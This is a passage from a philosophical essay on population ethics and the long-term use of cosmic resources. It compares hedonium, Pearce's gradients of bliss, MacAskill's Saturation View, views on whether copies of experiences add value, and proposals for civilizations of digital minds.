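Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, accepts that classical utilitarianism leads to hedonium and contrasts it with a future he finds much easier to want. He calls hedonium "utilitronium", meaning matter and energy optimized for raw bliss. In the shockwave, self-replicating probes would spread this material through the Milky Way and then neighbouring galaxies at close to the speed of light. Classical utilitarians give future pleasure the same weight as present pleasure, so Pearce infers that they should work towards the shockwave now, even if it is thousands of years away.

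His alternative is life motivated by "gradients of intelligent bliss". Engineers would raise the whole range of feeling so far that a future mind's worst moments would be better than a present mind's best. Feelings would still rise and fall with events, and the falls would still be informative. For example, a mind that learned of a danger would feel less wonderful than before, which would give it a reason to act.

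Pearce thinks that intelligence requires this variation in pleasure. Direct electrical stimulation of the brain's reward areas is uniformly rewarding, so it cannot help anyone tell good news from bad or a sound argument from a poor one. Minds whose pleasure varies could look after themselves and their surroundings indefinitely, while constant bliss would be a disadvantage in any population that had to survive by its own efforts. This is less of a problem for hedonium if an unfeeling AI maintains the hardware, which would take some energy.

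Pearce also asks why almost everyone finds utilitronium unattractive. One reason is that people expect to lose themselves in it, whereas a higher range of feeling seems to leave most of their memories and values in place. Pearce doubts that this is decisive, because people seldom complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long or that they lose their sense of self during it. But he also says that the prospect of utilitronium can motivate only the rare person who loves simple systems. A plan that motivates so few people is unlikely to win control of much of the share, even if the argument for it is sound.

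Pearce's compromise is to launch the shockwave outside the biosphere, or outside the region where future minds live. Almost everything within reach would become utilitronium, apart from an island or archipelago of minds with gradients of well-being. He expects most opponents not to care about inert matter beyond their own world, and says people today would probably not mind if someone converted a rock on the far side of the Moon into utilitronium. He calls the compromise inelegant in theory but effective in practice. The compromise is close to Bostrom's preserve, except that the inhabitants would have redesigned their own feelings.

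Pearce is a negative utilitarian, who regards the prevention of suffering as the only moral aim. In an interview with William Joy on HedWeb, he says that his view does not oblige a future superintelligence to destroy a blissful civilization for the sake of a shockwave. On his view, hedonium in an empty galaxy would have no value in itself, and creating it would risk producing suffering by mistake. He still favours gradients of bliss, because they would remove even boredom and disappointment from existing minds.

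### Goods that hedonium leaves out

The most famous objection to hedonism is a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. In it, a machine can give you any experiences you like by stimulating your brain while you float in a tank. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend, and you would not remember choosing the machine. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, and inferred that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

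Hedonists have replied that people may refuse to enter the experience machine because they dislike giving up the life they have. If you learned that you had been in it all along and could leave for a very different life outside, you might hesitate, and that reluctance would favour staying in the machine. Hedonists can add that refusing shows what people want, which may differ from what is good for them. Creating hedonium would also not require anyone to give up an existing life, since its minds would have no friends or projects before they existed.

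In a variation that removes most of these complications, parents choose between two lives for a child who is not yet born. The child will feel exactly the same in both, but the friends are real in one and simulations without feelings in the other. Most parents would surely choose the real friends. Nobody's present life is at stake, and the parents are in roughly the position of people designing minds for the share. A hedonist has to call this preference a habit formed in a world where false friends usually end up hurting people. That explanation is possible, but I think few parents would change their minds on hearing it.

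The choice between two equally pleasant lives does not show how much pleasure the parents would give up for real friends. Hedonium's advocates claim that it yields vastly more pleasure per joule, and someone could think that friendship matters and still prefer a thousand times as much happiness. On the other hand, the machine provides the appearance of friendship and achievement, and hedonium might lack even that.

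Perfectionists, who hold that excellence, knowledge and achievement are good in themselves, object that a galaxy of hedonium would contain no discoveries, no works of art and no one who had become good at anything. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future full of "happiness machines" that experience bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth. On an objective-list theory, this future might lose almost everything of value. They also give the hedonist's reply that if conscious experience is all that matters, a future of striving, understanding and aesthetic appreciation could waste most of the resources that would have supported happiness machines.

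Each side can therefore accuse the other of near-total waste, and every known compromise in the design of the unit requires both to give something up. Pearce's gradients come closest to satisfying both. His minds could investigate and create while feeling better than any human ever has, so a perfectionist would have much less to object to. The hedonist would lose the pleasure that the computation used for intelligence could have produced instead. If that computation took a tenth of the energy and changed nothing else, she would lose a tenth of the pleasure. If it took 99.9%, the gradients would be almost as wasteful by her standards as an ordinary civilization. Nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth.

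Pluralists hold that several distinct things are good in themselves, and pleasure can be one of them. They object that hedonium keeps only one of these goods. A LessWrong entry on the subject explains that people who dislike the idea of an AI filling the universe with blissful material take their dislike as evidence for pluralism, since it suggests that not all final values reduce to happiness.

Whether a pluralist should reject hedonium depends on how the goods combine. Suppose a fraction x of the share goes to pleasure and the rest to knowledge, and that a unit of resources buys 1,000 times as much pleasure as knowledge. If total value is the sum of the two, it equals

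1,000x + (1 − x),

which is highest when x is 1. This pluralist cares about knowledge and should still choose nothing but hedonium, because pleasure is the cheaper way to produce value. If total value is the product, it equals

1,000x(1 − x),

which is highest when x is one half. Multiplying by 1,000 raises every option equally, so the efficiency of pleasure makes no difference to the division. A future of pure hedonium would then be worth nothing.

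Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that views which care less about scale might multiply goods in this way, with factors including happiness, autonomy and diversity. A pluralist who objects to hedonium needs either to multiply goods or to limit how much value pleasure can add, because the claim that there are many goods is not enough to support the objection.

### People as containers

Another objection is that utilitarians treat people as mere containers of value. The philosopher Peter Singer wrote that, on the total view, it is as if sentient beings were receptacles, and breaking one would not matter if its contents could be moved to another without spilling. Hedonium looks like the extreme case, since its designers would choose receptacles only for how much pleasure they hold.

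Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, agrees that the objection succeeds against some utilitarians but defends others. One vulnerable view is what he calls utility fundamentalism, whose adherents care about pleasure and pain themselves and not about the individuals who feel them. If Bob is in agony, they want to end the agony, and helping Bob is a side effect. Chappell considers this perverse. He prefers welfarism, on which pleasure is good because it is good for the person who feels it. If both became convinced that a certain pain was good for Bob, the welfarist would lose her basic reason to remove it, but the fundamentalist would still want it gone.

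Welfarists could still treat people as interchangeable. Chappell imagines a consequentialist who has two poisoned people in front of her and enough antidote for one. She is as indifferent between them as she would be between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell argues that she is wrong to value only the total, which makes each person just a means of adding to it. A better utilitarian would value each person's welfare separately. She would be torn between the two, and whichever one she saved, she would regret the loss of the other for that person's own sake.

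The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that nobody could value total welfare for itself and each person's welfare only as a means, because the total just is everyone's welfare taken together (quoted in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, Chappell's 2018 response to his criticism). The money example suggests that someone could, since a person can want to be rich without caring about any particular banknote, even though her wealth consists of banknotes and similar things. Wilson (2006), in *Respect of Utilitarianism*, defends hedonists on different grounds. He argues that pleasures are states of individuals, so whoever values a pleasure thereby values the individual who has it.

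Chappell's defence gives a clearer reason to protect existing people than to create new ones. He also argues that death can be bad beyond the loss of future pleasure, because it cuts short a person's plans and projects. A utilitarian who accepts this has a reason not to replace living humans with slightly happier beings. But an empty galaxy has nobody whose plans could be cut short. Its possible inhabitants are not particular people whom we could wrong by not creating them, and Chappell says that concern for them must be, in a sense, impersonal. He considers the possibility that distant future people are unavoidably interchangeable to us. If they are, he thinks this would be true on every moral theory and would not count against utilitarianism in particular.

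The objection is therefore strongest against turning inhabited worlds into hedonium, which a compromise future avoids. It also applies somewhat to filling empty space if hedonium consists of flashes of pleasure that belong to no lasting subject, because a welfarist needs someone for the pleasure to be good for. She could count each flash as a very short-lived individual, and Chappell allows for valuing a person's momentary selves separately. She could also require that the pleasure belong to a mind that persists, which would exclude the smallest units of hedonium and might mean that producing the pleasure takes more resources.

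### When to choose it for part of the share

Devoting part of the share to hedonium makes most sense for a person who thinks that pleasure keeps adding value in proportion to resources while other goods approach a ceiling. She should fund the other goods until one more star system devoted to them would add less value than a system of hedonium, and give the rest to hedonium. A hedonist who thinks value grows in proportion to resources would want hedonium everywhere, and someone who gave it no value would want none.

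For example, let one system of hedonium be worth 1. Suppose that y systems devoted to knowledge, art and friendship are together worth

10^15 × y/(y + 100),

so that the other goods can never be worth more than 10^15 systems of hedonium. The value of one more system falls to 1 when (y + 100)² reaches 10^17, which happens at about 300 million systems. The other 10^22 or so would go to hedonium. This person could think that hedonism is false and still choose pleasure for nearly everything. If she thought that pleasure had a ceiling too, or that the goods multiplied, the division would be quite different.

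She would also need some confidence that the material would feel pleasure. A 1% chance would cut its expected value to a hundredth, though a large enough advantage in efficiency could make up for that. But the same doubt may apply to digital civilizations. If no computer can be conscious, neither use produces any pleasure, so that possibility gives her no reason to prefer one to the other. Only doubts specific to hedonium, such as whether a brief, isolated process could feel anything, matter for the comparison.

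The danger of pain sets a stricter condition. If there is a probability p that the project produces dolorium instead of hedonium, its expected value per joule is (1 − p)H − pD, which is positive only if p is below H/(H + D). That limit is 50% if D equals H, about 9% if D is ten times H, and about 1% if D is a hundred times H. A negative utilitarian would accept no risk of dolorium, since on that view the pleasure counts for nothing. Errors that produced only worthless material would be less serious, though measuring pleasure wrongly could still waste the entire region.

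Finally, she should commit few resources while the best design remains uncertain. Pilot projects in empty systems would let researchers compare designs before anyone converted a galaxy, provided they could tell a machine that feels bliss from one that only reports it. Energy used on a poor design can't be recovered, and the argument for hedonium assumes that resources are fixed, so its supporters have as much reason as anyone to wait for a better design.

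## Whether copies of the same experience add value

In the argument for hedonium, every copy of a blissful moment counts in full. Someone might reject this because she doubts that the billionth machine, doing exactly what the others do, produces another experience. Or she might accept that there are a billion experiences but deny that each adds the same value. These doubts are easy to confuse, but they lead to quite different plans for the share.

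### One experience or two

In *Quantity of experience* (2006), Bostrom considers how many experiences there are when two brains are in exactly the same physical state. Duplication is the thesis that there are two experiences, which feel the same but are distinct. Unification is the thesis that there is only one, which both brains support. Bostrom sets aside the separate question of whether there would be one person or two.

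Bostrom defends Duplication mainly by showing what would follow if it were false. On Unification, copying a brain that is in severe pain adds no pain, so the pain is no reason not to make the copy. Torturing someone would also add no pain if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. Bostrom thinks it quite likely that the universe is infinite. Random processes have a tiny chance of assembling a human brain in any given state, so in infinite space every possible human brain state would almost certainly occur somewhere, whatever people on Earth did. On Unification, nobody could then cause any additional pain or pleasure.

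Unification would also undermine ordinary evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers get a faulty reading of 3.1. A reading of 2.7 is still good evidence because, if the true value is 2.7, far more observers get that reading than 3.1. On Unification, each distinct experience of a reading exists exactly once, so faulty readings would be as common as correct ones.

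Bostrom's arguments show that Unification has implausible consequences, but they are not direct evidence about how brains produce experience. The evidential argument and the argument that nobody could cause pain if Unification were true also depend on a universe large enough to contain every human experience. The case of the copied brain in pain doesn't depend on the size of the universe, and it is the hardest for a defender of Unification to answer.

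If Duplication is true, a designer of hedonium needs to know when one machine becomes two. Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program has experiences, and he imagines splitting such a computer lengthwise. Drawing an imaginary plane through every copper wire changes nothing. Inserting insulation along the plane leaves the same currents flowing, but current blocked in one half can no longer flow through the other. Moving the insulated halves apart adds nothing further, so the second experience must arise when the insulation goes in.

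An engineer could also insulate the parts one by one, so that the machine duplicated fragments of the experience before the whole. Or suppose each logic gate follows its rule with a probability of 99%, and on one lucky run they all do. If engineers made the gates less and less reliable, lucky runs would gradually change from running the program to producing random noise that happens to match it. Bostrom thinks it implausible that experience would stop abruptly at some exact level of reliability. He suggests that its quantity falls smoothly instead, so that a machine could produce 0.85 of an experience. There would be less of the experience, but it would feel no fainter.

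Both results are relevant to how much pleasure a joule of energy can produce. A thick wire might waste matter that could instead form several thin, insulated circuits, each with its own experience. Unreliable parts might reduce the quantity of bliss even in runs where no errors occur.

It is also unclear how to count an experience that two minds share. Suppose two friends share the sensations of one hand, and someone hits it with a hammer. There is one sensation but two people in agony, so it seems wrong to count the pain once. But counting each subject can also go wrong. Your body without one cell is arguably a thing that could feel, and so is your body without a different cell. If all these overlapping bodies count, the same blow is worse for a large person than for a small one, because the large person has more cells to leave out.

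One solution is to count each experience once but say that a sensation is bad mostly because of what it does to the rest of a mind, such as the fear it causes or the plans it interrupts. The blow then counts about twice for the two friends, who have separate fears and plans, and about once for the overlapping bodies, which share nearly everything. This solution works only if the unpleasantness of a pain depends on the whole mind, which neuroscience could still disprove. If this solution is right, wiring a million minds to one stream of bliss would not multiply its value unless each mind also had a good deal of its own experience.

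### Why a second copy might count for less

Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* (2009) describes a case in which copies seem to matter less than their number suggests. You learn that everyone on Earth lives in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running on separate computers. The organization that maintains them is running out of money. It can either shut down 99 copies and keep one until the end of the universe, or take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving copies is one either way, but Dai would choose to keep one for certain and guesses that most people would too. He calls this intuition "identical copy immortality" and thinks it also explains why people see little value in a universe filled with copies of one blissful mind.

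One commenter attributed the preference to ordinary risk aversion. Another replied that people avoid risks with money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last, so someone who avoids risks with copies still has to explain why the later copies are worth less. Dai asked whether a partial belief in Unification explains the preference, or whether two identical experiences can exist and still be worth less than twice as much as one.

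A variation in the comments helps distinguish these explanations. Suppose another organization is certain to keep 50 more copies running. Someone who accepts Unification is now indifferent between the options, because the experiences will exist anyway. Someone who values x copies at x/(x + 1) still prefers the safe option, but only by 0.9808 to 0.9805, compared with 0.5 to 0.01 without the extra copies. Most people would find it hard to say whether they are exactly or only very nearly indifferent, which may be why intuition alone cannot settle the question.

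Dai does not claim to have a theory. He points out that the intuition seems to imply too much, since copies of us may also exist in other quantum branches or other possible worlds. If surviving copies made death unimportant, we should hardly mind dying here, but few people feel that way.

### How standard theories come to favour copies

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) is MacAskill's draft of a theory he developed in discussion with Tarsney. It begins by comparing two worlds of the same enormous size. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, and people differ greatly in character, interests and achievements. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but two widely accepted principles imply that Homogeneity is.

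Pareto holds that if the same individuals exist in two worlds, and everyone is at least as well off in one of them and someone is better off, then that world is better. Anonymity holds that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same number of individuals at each level of welfare. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that Variety has three people with welfare levels of 8, 9 and 10. The proof then has three steps:

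1. Raise everyone in Variety to 10 and leave the character of each life unchanged. Two people gain and nobody loses, so by Pareto the improved world is better than Variety.
2. Homogeneity has three copies of the best life, each with a welfare of 10. The improved world also has three lives at 10, so by Anonymity the two are equally good.
3. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

The argument works for any number of people. It applies to the total, average and prioritarian views, because all three depend only on levels of welfare. The conclusion by itself may not seem so bad, since Homogeneity contains three more units of welfare. Step 2 is harder to accept, because it implies that variety adds nothing even when the varied lives are exactly as good as the copies.

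MacAskill uses the term "monoculture problem" for the implication that, on almost all existing theories and not only the total view, the best future would consist of copies of the most efficient kind of life. A reader of his blog suggested that the problem is less serious if a person's welfare depends on other people. If a good friendship requires two people who differ, for example, the best future would have to copy whole communities rather than one contented person. The reader found a universe full of copies of an improved Earth much less troubling.

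### How the Saturation View works

The Saturation View assigns every possible kind of experience, or type, a place in an imagined landscape, with similar types close together. Each good experience adds light to its own place and to places nearby, in proportion to its welfare. The brighter a place already is, the less each further experience adds, and no place can exceed a maximum brightness. The value of a world is the sum of the light from good experiences minus a similar sum for bad ones:

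V = Σ φ(I⁺) − Σ φ(I⁻).

Here I⁺ is the amount of positive welfare reaching a place, I⁻ is the amount of suffering, and the sums run over all places. The function φ rises towards 1 at a decreasing rate. In the full theory, an integral replaces the sums, and some places can count for more than others.

MacAskill illustrates the idea with nine types of experience in a three-by-three grid and φ(x) = x/(x + 1). The eight outer types have substantial welfare, and the centre type covers experiences that are barely good or barely bad. He divides the welfare of an outer experience equally among its own cell and every adjacent cell, including diagonal ones. That makes four cells for a corner type and six for a type in the middle of a side. The welfare of a barely good experience goes only to the centre cell.

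Each cell can contribute at most 1, and no number of copies of a single type can be worth more than 6. Experiences spread over all the outer types reach every cell, including the centre, so their value can approach 9. The table compares a given amount of welfare concentrated in one side type with the same amount spread evenly over the eight outer types.

| Total welfare | One side type | All eight outer types |
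|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
| 600 | 5.94 | 8.85 |
| Limit | 6 | 9 |

Variety makes almost no difference when there is little welfare, because φ is nearly linear near zero. At a welfare of 600, variety outweighs a large loss of efficiency. Even with ten times as much welfare, the uniform world would be worth only 5.99.

The ratio of 6 to 9 comes only from the size of the grid. MacAskill expects the real landscape to have at least trillions of trillions of types, each of which reaches only a tiny part of it, so a monoculture would miss nearly all the possible value. He also expects φ to stay almost straight until a type has a great many copies, so the view would agree closely with the total view about any population that has existed so far. It also differs from Unification, on which a second identical experience adds nothing, because two copies of a blissful mind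 would be worth nearly twice as much as one.

The theory also addresses an old problem for the total view. If only total value matters, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than billions of excellent lives, which Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. In the nine-cell model, barely good experiences can never be worth more than 1 in total. MacAskill admits that he chose this limit partly to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, so avoiding it is weaker evidence for the theory. He also argues independently that barely good experiences cover less of the landscape, because experiences such as creative insight or awe do not come in barely good forms.

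A commenter on the forum summary, also called *The Saturation View*, objected that designers could build endlessly complex lives in which great joys and great miseries almost cancel out, and that these lives would never saturate anything because each would be different. The draft caps the value of the whole landscape, so the value of these lives could not grow forever. But MacAskill grants that a vast population of them could be better than a population of excellent lives, and says this does not seem repugnant to him.

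### Arguments for valuing variety

MacAskill thinks that most people who could live for an extraordinarily long time without getting bored would choose a wide range of wonderful experiences over repeating the best possible moment forever. Utilitarians already hold that the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, so he suggests that they should want variety across lives as well as within one.

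Another argument is that the first instance of something good seems to have special value. Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than any of its replicas, and reaching the South Pole for the first time seems a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. If so, the same may be true of experiences. A hedonist, who values only experiences, could also use the Saturation View to explain what was special about the original statue, since it made a new kind of experience possible.

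Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, argues that variety matters even within hedonism. He discusses the philosopher Fred Feldman's character Porky, who spends many happy years having sex with pigs and has no other pleasures. Porky's life does not seem to go very well, no matter how long it lasts. Bramble explains this partly by arguing that a pleasure adds nothing in itself to a person's lifetime welfare if it feels no different from pleasures they have already had. Bodily pleasures soon become repetitive, while the pleasures of love, learning and art keep changing.

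The obvious counterexample is a daily cup of coffee. Bramble replies that many pleasures that seem repeated contain something new, such as the company of different friends, and that purely repeated ones can still rest or refresh us for new pleasures. This explains much of coffee's value, but it is hard to believe that a familiar pleasure has no value of its own to someone who savours it.

His principle also applies only within one life, so it helps hedonism's critics less than they might hope. A single mind that felt the same bliss for a billion years would gain almost nothing after the first moments, but a trillion short-lived minds could each feel that bliss once, and it would be new to every one of them. Someone who combined Bramble's account with the total view would reject an enormous unchanging mind but could still fill space with brief copies. To value variety across minds, they would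 need the Saturation View or something like it.

### Objections to the Saturation View

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that nobody benefits from variety across lives. Moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and no one better off, so it violates Pareto. In *The Saturation View*, a blog post answering comments on the draft, MacAskill replies that the value lies in the pattern of the whole world. Anyone who thinks that nature or art has value apart from people's welfare must also reject strict Pareto. The theory keeps a restricted form of Pareto, under which raising people's welfare is always an improvement if the types stay the same. It therefore accepts step 1 of the earlier proof and rejects step 2.

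This reply shows that Thornley's objection applies to other theories as well, but not that it is mistaken. A welfarist who never accepted that nature matters apart from anyone's welfare can apply the objection to all of these theories. MacAskill's other reply compares the galaxy to a single life. Someone who chooses varied experiences makes some moments less good than they could have been, and it would be odd to object on behalf of those moments if the life as a whole is richer. But one person lives through that whole life, whereas nobody lives through all the lives in a galaxy. MacAskill suggests that, morally speaking, we might all be living one life, and the strength of his analogy depends on how plausible that is.

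Variety might also be valuable only as a means, because it helps a civilization explore and learn, and is a sensible hedge for people who don't know which experiences are best. MacAskill says that Homogeneity still seems worse to him even allowing for these benefits. A commenter on the forum copy of his replies, *The Saturation View: Some Responses*, was not convinced. Given a choice between an amazing experience and a slightly lesser one, with no memory of having had either before, the commenter would pick the amazing one. A person who chose this way every day would end up with the endless repetition that most people reject when they choose a whole life at once. Memory may explain the difference, since people who forgot each repetition would never find their lives repetitive.

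Another commenter, Vitalik, worried about inequality, because the theory could favour spending extra resources on one unusual person over sharing them among a billion people with similar, fairly good lives. MacAskill accepts that this can happen, but he doesn't count welfare as part of a type, so making someone richer adds no variety unless her life also changes in kind. He prefers to apply the theory to experiences instead of whole lives, partly because it would otherwise favour people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary ones.

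Suffering causes the most trouble for the theory. If bad experiences saturate as good ones do, a billion different tortures are worse than a billion copies of the worst of them. MacAskill has only a weak intuition that this is wrong, and notes that the theory could avoid it by treating all bad experiences as a single type. A more serious problem, which he calls "cheap suffering", is that once a world contains enough of some kind of suffering, more of the same hardly matters. Adding any amount of it could then be an improvement if it came with one barely good life. A reader of Forethought's newsletter imagines a universe that already has plenty of bliss and torment, where infinitely many people go from similar perfect bliss to similar eternal torment so that one person can eat a sweet.

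Counting every unit of suffering in full would avoid this result, but it would limit how good the world could be without limiting how bad it could be, which can make extinction look better than settling space. MacAskill considers the treatment of suffering the strongest argument against his theory, and says that the alternatives also have very implausible implications. Someone who used the theory to plan the share could apply it only to good experiences and accept the extreme caution that follows.

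A final objection is that the landscape may already be fully lit. In an infinite and sufficiently varied universe, every kind of experience happens infinitely often, so no new experience could make any part of the landscape brighter. MacAskill considers accepting this but leans towards using hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities, so that an extra experience would add an infinitely small amount of value.

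That solution may bring monoculture back, for the same reason that a ceiling on the value of a vast universe leaves humanity's own contribution nearly linear. Humanity's part is so small compared with the rest that creating twice as much welfare of one type adds about twice as much value, and splitting it between two equally common types adds no more than keeping it together. If the universe were already saturated, the best plan would be to repeat whichever type offered the best combination of efficiency and rarity elsewhere. Humans would have no reason to make their own part varied, even though the universe as a whole would be.

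### Populating space

Someone who accepts Duplication and thinks each copy counts in full would repeat one design, as the argument for hedonium recommends. She would work on finding the best unit to copy, making it reliable and separating the copies properly. If welfare depends on relationships, the unit might be a town or a planet.

Unification changes this plan little. An exact copy adds no value on that view, but a mind that sees a slightly different shade in the background has a new experience, which adds its full value under the total view. As MacAskill points out, the best future would then be a huge number of lives with only trivial differences. Creating these differences would take few extra resources, since 200 background details with two options each allow about 10^60 combinations. Such small variations would do little to answer the objection that a monoculture is depressing.

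The Saturation View favours wide exploration, at least if other civilizations have left much of the landscape unrealised. Someone who accepted it would start with the most efficient type and later add others. Suppose the best type yields r times as much welfare per joule as the next best, and the two do not overlap in the landscape. With φ(x) = x/(x + 1), she should begin on the next type when (1 + x)² reaches r, where x is the welfare already produced by the best one. If r is 100, she should begin when the best type has reached 90% of its maximum value, and if r is a million, when it has reached 99.9%.

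Exploration would also have to go well beyond lives like ours. MacAskill notes that even an extremely diverse future of joyful lives would achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all those lives were human-inspired and none resembled an AI's or an alien's. Separate civilizations might not produce this range unless they coordinated, because each could settle on the same best life.

How many types of experience the share could bring close to their maximum value depends on how soon copies begin to saturate. MacAskill gives the example of a type that needs more than 10^36 copies to get halfway to its maximum. If each reachable galaxy could hold 10^45 happy beings, the number Haggstrom imagined for the Milky Way, the whole share could hold about 2 × 10^55, enough to bring some 2 × 10^19 types to that level. But if saturation began only at 10^60 copies, value would rise almost in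 proportion to the number of copies, even if the whole share went to one type. Someone who accepted the Saturation View would then fill the share with the single most efficient design, just as a hedonist with a linear view would.

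## Creating many civilizations of digital minds

Anyone who thinks a good future needs more than good feelings has a reason to reject hedonium, however many kinds of pleasure it contains. The usual alternative is to fill the share with societies. Suppose solar collectors around a star power computers that run towns of a few thousand digital minds each. The residents live in virtual surroundings where nobody goes hungry or falls ill. One group has spent thirty years on a proof, and a rival group thinks it has found a gap in it. Other residents, some of whom have fallen out with each other, run a theatre, bring up new minds or write the town's history.

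Distance would keep towns of digital minds apart if those minds thought quickly. Light takes about eight minutes to travel from the Sun to the Earth. A message over that distance would seem to take nearly six days to a mind running a thousand times faster than a human brain, and about sixteen years to one running a million times faster. One star could therefore hold a great many separate cultures.

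### Why good feelings might not be enough

In *Value is Fragile*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) gives the best-known argument for this kind of future. He claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. He imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might replay a single highly optimized experience until the end of time. A mind that wanted the feelings of discovery and love, but not the things those feelings are about, would always feel that it had just made a breakthrough or met the perfect partner, without ever having done either. An agent that wanted discoveries but placed no value on experience would make real ones with nobody there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky isn't sure such an agent is possible.

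Hedonium would combine the faults of the mind that never gets bored and the mind that has only feelings. Yudkowsky thinks that losing just one such value can make the future worthless. In effect, he multiplies some goods instead of adding them, so easily produced pleasure could not make up for their loss.

Yudkowsky's argument gives a hedonist little reason to agree, because the replayed experience is dull only to an onlooker and never bores the mind that has it. He also leaves most of the supporting argument to his earlier posts. His point about boredom is useful even to people who reject his conclusion. He argues that human boredom is a particular product of evolution, and that most possible goal-seeking systems would explore only while exploring helped them reach their goals, then repeat the best option they had found. If he is right, an AI will build varied societies only if the people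 who instruct it want variety.

He hopes for a galactic civilization of beings whose pleasures he could not share and whose life stories he could never understand, but he denies that such a civilization would arise from goals unrelated to human ones.

Yudkowsky also wrote a series of essays on what he calls Fun Theory, which LessWrong's *Fun Theory* defines as the study of how to design for fun in future societies. His *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) condenses the essays into advice for novelists and futurists. He argues there that challenge should replace drudgery, because a life of ease soon bores people, and that lives should keep improving in ways the person living them can't fully foresee. People should do things with their own brains and with tools they understand, and playing one great video game after another does not give them a life story. They should also live in groups small enough for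 many of them to be the best at something.

Some of the advice applies to an AI that runs the share. No powerful being should plan out anyone's life, and one simple way to prevent this is to choose good rules at the start, apply them equally to everyone, and then leave people alone. Telling people truths they have not yet worked out for themselves does not always help them. An AI that followed this advice would have to leave unsolved many problems that it could solve in a second.

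Yudkowsky drew his laws from human psychology, which digital minds need not share. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) list boredom, hunger and libido among the mechanisms that limit human enjoyment, and suggest that designers could relax all of them. The two positions are compatible if designers give a mind the desire for new things but don't make it tire of old ones. Such a mind would seek out new music and still love an old song at the hundredth hearing.

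### Friends who differ

Some objective-list theorists can explain why the inhabitants should be different people. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship might consist of loyalty, an understanding of each other's personalities and interests, and a shared history. Two exact copies running in step would meet these conditions only trivially, since each would understand the other by understanding itself, and neither could tell the other anything new. If friendship has to involve getting to know someone else, friends must differ. This is easy to arrange, because copies diverge as soon as they lead different lives, but it means creating at least two minds, and more likely a community.

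Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could have far more friendship, achievement and virtue than humans do. Designers might combine the elements of friendship in their most efficient form, so that minds could sustain more and deeper friendships for much longer. On one theory, the best achievements reach challenging goals through plans with many levels of increasingly detailed sub-plans. A digital mind could pursue such plans without losing motivation or focus. It could also begin life with extensive moral knowledge and never do wrong.

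A perfectionist would value such a population highly, although she might doubt that an achievement counts for as much when the achiever could never have given up. If she also holds a linear view, she should still want to fill the whole share with copies of the most efficient community. She needs a further commitment, such as the Saturation View, to prefer many different civilizations.

### More welfare from fewer resources

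Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They describe nine ways digital minds might qualify, and argue that with so many, at least one is likely to work. Some depend on a particular account of welfare. For example, if welfare consists in satisfying desires, digital minds could qualify by having desires that take very few resources to satisfy or are superhumanly strong. But comparing the strength of different beings' desires requires a common scale, and there is more than one way to construct one.

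The most obvious way to create many digital minds is to copy them. Software copies quickly, so population growth that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime, and each new mind could start out fully developed. But this would also make minds easy to replace. If businesses kept deleting old minds to make room for more productive ones, huge numbers of digital lives could be very short. Shulman and Bostrom say this might be a large deprivation for beings that could have lived much longer.

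Digital minds might also need fewer resources than humans. They need no physical housing or transport and suffer no disease or biological ageing. Shulman and Bostrom imagine an energy budget that could sustain either one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

Digital minds might also think much faster than humans, because computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human would live a thousand subjective years in each calendar year. It would also need about a thousand times the hardware, and more near the limits of the technology. Running faster therefore gives one mind more life but doesn't produce more life per joule. It matters most to people who want to benefit those who already exist and see no value in creating others. Rapid copying has a similar limit, because once every computer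 around a star is busy, the star's power determines how many minds can run.

Better feelings could raise the welfare of each mind. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish hedonic skew (spending more time in the good part of the range humans already feel) from hedonic range (reaching states beyond it). They consider a wider range more speculative, but support the idea with the evolutionary argument from Shulman's earlier essay. Changing living humans this much might require brain surgery and put their identity at risk, whereas a designer could build these feelings into a new mind.

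Size has the most direct bearing on whether the inhabitants should resemble humans. Suppose that a mind's welfare is proportional to c^a, where c is its computing power relative to a human's. If C is the total supply of computing power, measured in the same units, it supports C/c minds, and their total welfare is proportional to

C × c^(a − 1).

A mind's welfare may be proportional to its computing power raised to some power a. If a is 0.9, a fixed amount of computing power produces about twice as much welfare when it runs minds a thousandth of human size as when it runs human-sized ones. If a is 1.1, minds a thousand times larger than a human's produce about twice as much. Human-sized minds are best only if something changes at about their scale, such as a threshold below which a mind can hardly feel. Shulman and Bostrom think such a coincidence may be somewhat unlikely, though less so if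 well-being is defined by reference to human nature. They add that even a human-sized mind need not have a human structure. Much of the cortex processes detailed vision, yet a blind person seems just as aware as a sharp-sighted one.

Friendship and inquiry give a reason to expect some minimum size for minds, because a mind the size of an insect's could manage very little of either. But they give no reason to prefer human-sized minds to much larger ones.

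### How many lives one star could support

The number of digital minds that a star can run at once is

N = P × e / m,

where P is the star's power in watts, e is the number of operations that a computer performs per joule, and m is the number of operations per second that one mind needs.

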